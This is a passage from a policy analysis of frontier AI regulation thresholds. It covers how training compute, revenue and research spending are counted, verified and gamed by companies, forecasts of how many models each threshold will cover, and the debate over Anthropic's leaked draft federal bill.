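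Anthropic's and Alphabet's commitments to future spending are much closer than their sales. Anthropic has committed about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Rijo. Alphabet has committed $1.08 trillion (Rijo 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*), though some of that may be unrelated to AI. A competition authority that looked only at commitments might consider the two companies nearly equal.

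But Anthropic depends heavily on Google. It has promised to buy about $121.3 billion of Google's cloud services, and Google owns a stake in it worth more than $100 billion. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as Nolan reports. All three also sell it computing and compete with it. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that these suppliers could put their own computing needs first and learn about its business, according to Forlini. None of the six tests measures this kind of dependence. They also don't count the 1 billion users of Alphabet's Gemini app, a figure a competition authority would want to know.

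### Which results depend on unpublished numbers

The results for Safe Superintelligence are the most uncertain, because neither its largest training run nor its research budget is public. The cluster test result depends on how many chips it had before the Nvidia deal, which is unknown. If it already had 10,000 H100-equivalents, a tenfold increase would bring it to the threshold, provided the chips were in one cluster. The only fairly safe conclusion is that the California test would not catch it.

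The main unknown for DeepSeek is how much compute it used for models after V3. A run three times as large as V3's would fall just short of 10^25, and a slightly larger one would exceed it. Whether DeepSeek then met the AB 1 test would depend on its research budget, which nobody outside the company can check. DeepSeek is further from meeting the California test, which would require a run about 30 times as large as V3's and $500 million in revenue.

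The training compute of Google's and Anthropic's latest models is also secret, but both companies have such large computing resources that the missing figures matter little. Anthropic's budget was just as hard to check until the company prepared to sell shares. OpenAI has filed confidentially for its own share offering, which it expects in 2027, so its accounts may become public then.

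## How are the tests measured, avoided and kept up to date?

Even if DeepSeek and Safe Superintelligence published all their figures, a regulator would still need rules for adding them up. A developer might use one model to write training data for another, abandon two training runs, and then fine-tune the result of the third for months. The same model can be above or below a threshold depending on which of this work counts.

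### What counts as training compute

The EU counts more computation toward its threshold than California does. The AI Act's recital on the 10^25 threshold includes computation meant to improve a model before release, such as pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. SB 53 lists the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but not generating synthetic data.

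Synthetic data, which a model generates for use in training, can greatly change the total. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters generates 10 trillion tokens. At two operations per parameter for each token, this takes 2 × 10^24 operations. Training a new model with 50 billion parameters on those tokens takes another 3 × 10^24. But developers often keep only the best output. A developer that keeps one token in ten has to generate 100 trillion tokens, which takes 2 × 10^25 operations. The new model's total is then 2.3 × 10^25 if all the generated text counts, which exceeds the EU's threshold, and 3 × 10^24 if none of it counts, which does not.

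Failed runs are easier to deal with, because SB 53's threshold is based on the computing power used to train a particular model, and an abandoned run adds nothing to that model. Adding Clark's 50% allowance for bugs and failures would bring a final run of 7 × 10^25 operations to 1.05 × 10^26, just over the American threshold. Leaving failures out makes sense because they cost the developer money without making the model more capable. But if the developer restarts from a saved copy of an interrupted run, the computing done before the interruption contributed to the model and should count.

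A developer can also improve an old model instead of training a new one. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes a developer whose model is just below a threshold. Training a better model from scratch would exceed the threshold, but if the developer continued training the old one, each stage might stay below it. The 2023 executive order was unclear about whether to add the stages together. Pistillo and Villalobos would have counted fine-tuning once it exceeded 15% of the original training compute, because they found a statistically significant performance gain of about 2% from roughly that point. SB 53 avoids the problem by adding up all the stages carried out by the same developer.

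When a different company modifies the model, the law has to decide who is responsible for the result. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines use a one-third rule. If the original model took *C* operations to train and the modification takes *M*, the company that modifies it becomes a provider with its own duties when

M > C / 3.

For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, more than 500 times what the hypothetical start-up used. A company that can't find out or estimate *C* uses a third of the legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. SB 1047 set a fixed number and would have covered anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, to fine-tune a covered model.

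SB 53 has no special rule for modifying other companies' models and counts only the computing power the developer itself used, so its results can differ from the EU's in both directions. A company that modified Llama 3.1 405B with 2 × 10^25 operations would become a provider in the EU but not a frontier developer in California. A company that modified a 10^27 model with 3 × 10^26 operations would be a frontier developer in California but not a provider in the EU, because it would stay below the one-third limit. A fraction allows larger modifications to larger models, which is the opposite of what is needed if the largest models are the most dangerous.

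Continued learning is harder still, because a model that keeps learning from its work never finishes training, and its cumulative count will eventually exceed any fixed threshold. A model that starts at 8 × 10^25 operations and adds 2 × 10^24 a month reaches 10^26 after ten months, though its abilities don't suddenly change that day. Ball and Ramakrishnan's company-based reports would avoid this problem, since they don't depend on when a model is finished.

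Pistillo and Villalobos also suggest adjusting the count for methods that save compute. They would allow for a saving of up to tenfold when a developer reuses another model, for example through distillation, and of 20–76% when it expands an existing one. A distilled model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations might then count as 3 × 10^25. They also estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can replace about 99% of training compute. These adjustments would make the count a better guide to ability but a worse legal test. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the adjustments come from experiments designed for other purposes, and experts could reasonably choose different factors.

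### Revenue needs an accountant, research spending needs a definition

Accountants have detailed rules for measuring revenue, and auditors check the annual accounts of listed companies. Private American companies usually don't have to publish theirs, so a regulator needs the power to ask for them.

Even revenue leaves some room for choice. Suppose that customers pay $600 million for a developer's models through a cloud company's marketplace, and the cloud company keeps $120 million. The developer's revenue is $600 million if it counts as the seller, and $480 million if the cloud company does. Only the first figure exceeds California's threshold. Accounting standards determine which company counts as the seller, but the result depends on the contract, which the companies write.

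A threshold that counts only AI revenue also needs a method for dividing sales that are only partly due to AI. The June 2026 policy framework from Anthropic (2026) proposes a test of $500 million in "AI-derived revenue" but doesn't include such a method.

There is no ready-made figure for a company's spending on frontier AI research. Alphabet's accounts, for example, give only its total research budget. A law must therefore specify how to count shared staff and chips used both to serve customers and to run experiments. It must also specify when a purchase counts. If a laboratory buys $900 million worth of chips and uses them for five years, the law could count $900 million in the first year or $180 million in each of the five. The FRONTIER Act's July text partly deals with this by counting everything a company "pays or incurs" for AI development, however its accounts classify the spending.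 That wording favours counting the full $900 million in the first year, but officials would still have to decide which chips were for development.

### Who checks the figures

In most of these laws, the developer does the first calculation itself.

| Law or bill | Who works out whether the test is met | Who can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | The provider, which must notify the Commission | The Commission, which can demand documents and fine a provider for incorrect information |
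| California SB 53 | The developer | The Attorney General, who can seek penalties from large frontier developers |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Independent auditors from 2028, for large frontier developers |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The developer; large ones register with the Commerce Department | Auditors for large developers; licensed verification organisations for very large ones |
| EU Digital Services Act | The online service, which declares its user numbers | The Commission, before it designates the service |
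| US export rule of November 2026 | Chip suppliers and data centres | The Bureau of Industry and Security, when it decides on a licence |

The Attorney General has a role in enforcing SB 53 (O'Melveny, *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation*, 2025), but the Act does not require developers to report their compute totals to anyone. Ziosi's Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that California trusts companies to design their own safety practices and lets government bodies verify their claims about risks. This works when a company accepts that it is covered, but a company that wrongly decides it is below 10^26 operations publishes no framework and files no reports for those bodies to verify.

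Audits have the same weakness. An auditor in Illinois will visit companies that already regard themselves as large frontier developers and miss those that should but don't. A legislature could reduce the problem by requiring a short statement of training compute from every developer above, say, half the threshold, much as tax authorities ask people to file a return even if they owe nothing. Cloud companies' records of chip-hours could then help officials find developers that had not filed a statement.

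### Staying just below a threshold

No company is clearly known to have kept a model small, or split itself up, to escape a frontier AI law. But there has been little time for a case to appear, because SB 53 has applied only since January 2026 and the duties in New York and Illinois have not started.

Avoidance would also be hard to recognise. Economists often look for "bunching", an unusually large number of firms just below a threshold and few just above it. That requires many firms and reliable figures, but only about 30 public models were above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, and outsiders had estimated the compute for many of them. Motives are also unclear, because a developer that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations might be avoiding the law or just saving money. The best evidence that companies respond to such rules comes from other settings, such as the bank customers who split their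 transactions and the New York employers who decided that an AI rule didn't cover them.

The simplest way to avoid a compute threshold may be to choose a counting method that gives a lower total. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations and a developer uses H100s for 70 million chip-hours. The total is 8.8 × 10^25 operations if the developer assumes the chips ran at 35% of their rated speed, but 1.1 × 10^26 if it assumes 45%. A law could prevent this by naming one method, or by requiring developers to use their own measurements where they have them and keep the records.

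A company can time its spending to stay below a calendar-year threshold. For example, a laboratory that spends $90 million on research in the second half of 2027 and $90 million in the first half of 2028 has spent $180 million in 12 months. If it spends nothing else in either year, it stays below $100 million in both. A rolling 12-month total, like the one in SB 27, would put it over the threshold. Counting planned spending as well, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, can put a company over the threshold even earlier.

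### Dividing the work among companies

Laws usually deal with companies that split up to stay under a threshold by adding together those under common control, as SB 53 does for revenue. This rule is weaker for joint ventures, because if five technology companies each own 20% of a laboratory and none controls it, none of their revenue counts towards the laboratory's total. A legislature could lower the ownership share at which an investor's revenue counts, but a start-up with a rich minority investor might then enter the upper tier even though the investor had no duty to pay its bills.

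SB 53's revenue test combines a developer's revenue with its affiliates', but its compute test counts only what the developer itself used. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and passes it to a sister company, which trains it further with 2 × 10^25. Training has taken 1.1 × 10^26 operations in total, yet on a literal reading neither company has used more than 10^26. A court might well disregard the arrangement, but adding affiliates' compute to the definition would be safer.

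### How many models will the thresholds cover?

A threshold can also become outdated without anyone avoiding it, as the industry grows past it. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed each of several compute thresholds by the end of 2028. They assume that the compute available for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of two annual growth rates, with a detailed forecast of 3.4-fold given three times the weight of the 6.3-fold growth in training compute between 2017 and 2023. They also assume that 40% of the available compute goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

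The next step is to divide the training compute among models of different sizes. In the data for 2017 to 2023, the share of a year's training compute that went to models of size *m* or smaller was roughly

F(m) = (m / M)^k,

where *M* is the size of the year's largest model and *k* is between 0.9 and 1.1. If *k* is 1, models within a factor of ten of the largest get 90% of the compute. Finally, the largest model uses between 5% and 50% of the year's total. Kumar and Manning ran the forecast 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The table gives the median results, with 90% intervals in brackets.

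| Models | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total above 10^25 FLOP by year's end | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Total above 10^26 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Total above 10^27 | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

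The number of models above a fixed threshold grows faster every year, but the number near the frontier hardly changes. A little calculus shows why. Let *s* be the largest model's share of the year's training compute and *L* the threshold. If *k* is 1, the number of new models above the threshold in a year is about

n = ln(M / L) / s.

If *L* is fixed, *M* / *L* grows about fourfold a year, so its logarithm rises by about 1.4. With *s* at 16%, near the middle of the assumed range on a logarithmic scale, the number of new models covered each year then rises by about nine annually. If *L* is always a tenth of *M*, however, the logarithm stays at 2.3 and *n* at about 15. In that case, *n* depends on how concentrated the industry is, not on total compute. If the largest model took half of all training compute, only about five models would be covered.

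Kumar and Manning tested the method on the years 2020 to 2023, and the real counts fell within its intervals, though often close to the edge. The forecast probably misses some models, because the database it uses lists only notable ones. It may also include some that the laws don't cover, such as models available only in China. Because the forecast counts models, and a company with six models above 10^26 operations is still one frontier developer under California law, the number of supervised companies will grow more slowly than these figures.

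The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* cites an Epoch AI forecast that matches the figures given earlier, roughly 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The figure of 30 lies between Kumar and Manning's medians for the end of 2026 and the end of 2027. In February 2025, Grok 3 became the first model to pass 10^26 operations, so the American threshold could go from covering one model to more than 200 in about five years.

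### David Sacks and the 10^25 threshold

These forecasts explain part of the argument over Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico published after it leaked on 16 October 2026. The next day David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected in a post, asking whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier. According to 24/7 Wall St., he thought some of the draft's ideas might be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. He returned to the subject on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and reports his argument that well-funded laboratories could bear the costs more easily than small ones.

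When the EU chose its threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations in 2023, it was about half the estimated training compute of GPT-4. The threshold is now about a hundredth of what the leading models use.

But compute is only half of the test Anthropic has proposed in public. Let *C* be the operations used to train a developer's largest model, *A* its yearly AI revenue and *S* its yearly spending on AI research and development. The June framework would cover a developer if

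C > 10^25 and (A > $500 million or S > $1 billion).

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, called the draft a translation of that framework into legislative language. If the draft kept both conditions, a start-up that spent $4 million on a 10^25 run would have no duties under it. Newcomer, a technology newsletter, had made this point about the framework before the draft leaked. In August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to Sacks's charge that the company wanted rules only it could afford. He said that many of the rules Anthropic had supported exempted companies with low revenue or low spending on training, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026).

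That reply largely answers Sacks's objection for small start-ups, but less fully for established software companies. As AI becomes part of ordinary software, more of these companies will earn $500 million from it, and a training run of 10^25 operations will soon be a minor expense. A company that sells accounting software could then be covered because it had trained a modest model of its own. "Most of Silicon Valley" is still an exaggeration, but the number of companies like this that are covered would grow unless someone adjusted the thresholds.

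The same test also leaves out some companies a safety advocate would want to include. A laboratory with no revenue that spent $300 million a year on research would not be covered, however large its models were.

Most of the other criticism was that the draft was too weak. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, describes a company on the defensive. The main complaints in Hashim (2026), *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, are that evaluators could certify themselves, that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a court before it could block a model, and that the draft would override state laws. Hashim also calls the draft rigid, because the department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Cimino promised to revise the language on state laws. Sacks and the safety advocates could both be right,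 because a bill can cover too many companies and still require too little of them.

The deeper disagreement is about the threshold's purpose. Sacks's question assumes that the threshold should rise as the largest models grow. Kumar and Manning point out that this depends on whether danger comes from the absolute amount of compute or from a model's position relative to the leaders. If a model trained with 10^25 FLOP can help someone make a biological weapon, it doesn't become safer when another company trains one with a hundred times more compute. More efficient training also makes newer models at that level more capable than older ones. But if the aim is early warning of new abilities, the largest models matter most, and 10^25 is now too low.

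### Ways to keep a threshold up to date

| Method | Who changes the scope | Effect on certainty | Discretion for officials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold relative to the largest model | Nobody; it moves by formula | Low, because a developer's status depends on its rivals' training runs | Little |
| California's annual review | The legislature, on a department's advice | High from year to year | Almost none |
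| EU power to amend | The Commission, unless the Parliament or Council objects | Medium | Considerable |
| Designation of individual models | The regulator | Low for developers below the threshold | Most |
| Purpose clause | Nobody; it limits whoever has the power to change the scope | Higher than the same power without a clause | Reduced |

Kumar and Manning describe how a relative threshold might work. Every three months, the regulator would identify the largest existing model, and the rules would apply to new models trained with at least a tenth of its compute. If the largest model had used 10^27 operations, the threshold would be 10^26. If a developer then trained a model with 3 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would rise to 3 × 10^26, and a company planning a run of 2 × 10^26 would no longer be covered. That company could not have predicted the change, because its rivals keep their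 plans secret. Regulators would have a steady workload, but one developer's huge training run could free all its competitors from the rules. A cap on the threshold would prevent the worst cases, for instance if it were set at a level at which tests had already found dangerous abilities.

California's review has the opposite fault. Companies know exactly whether the law covers them, but only the legislature can change its definitions. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, the number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations nearly doubles during 2027, so if the legislature took a year to act, the law might cover nearly twice as many models by then. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, SB 1047 would have let a state agency set the compute threshold from January 2027.

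The European Commission can amend its thresholds to account for better algorithms or more efficient hardware. This is faster than passing a new law, and the Parliament and the Council can each block a change. But a company planning a training run a year ahead has to guess what the Commission will do, and lobbyists always have a reason to press it for changes. Designating individual models is even less predictable, but it lets officials respond to one dangerous model without changing the threshold for everyone.

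Arnold and Bernardo (2025) argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, comments from the Institute for Law & AI, that every threshold will become obsolete and that legislators should plan for it. They take seriously the fear that an agency will use a law on extreme risks to regulate ordinary chatbots, and they propose a purpose clause to prevent this. The clause might allow an agency to extend the law only to the most advanced models in some field or to those that substantially increase a named risk. They would also add fixed review dates, advance notice and a list of the evidence the agency must consider. A purpose clause can't remove discretion entirely, because people will disagree about which models are "most advanced", and some of those disagreements will go to court.

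Some proposals would eventually replace the compute threshold with criteria based on capabilities. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Anthropic's framework would have an agency review the criteria at least once a year, with safeguards against too much discretion, and suggests adopting a capability threshold later. Capability criteria would track danger more closely than compute does, but the tests they depend on are not yet reliable enough.

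Until those tests improve, the best compromise seems to be letting an agency change the compute threshold within limits. A legislature could let the agency set it anywhere between 10^25 and 10^27 operations, once a year and with six months' notice. Developers would know how far the threshold could move before their next training run, and the agency could correct an outdated figure without waiting for a new law.
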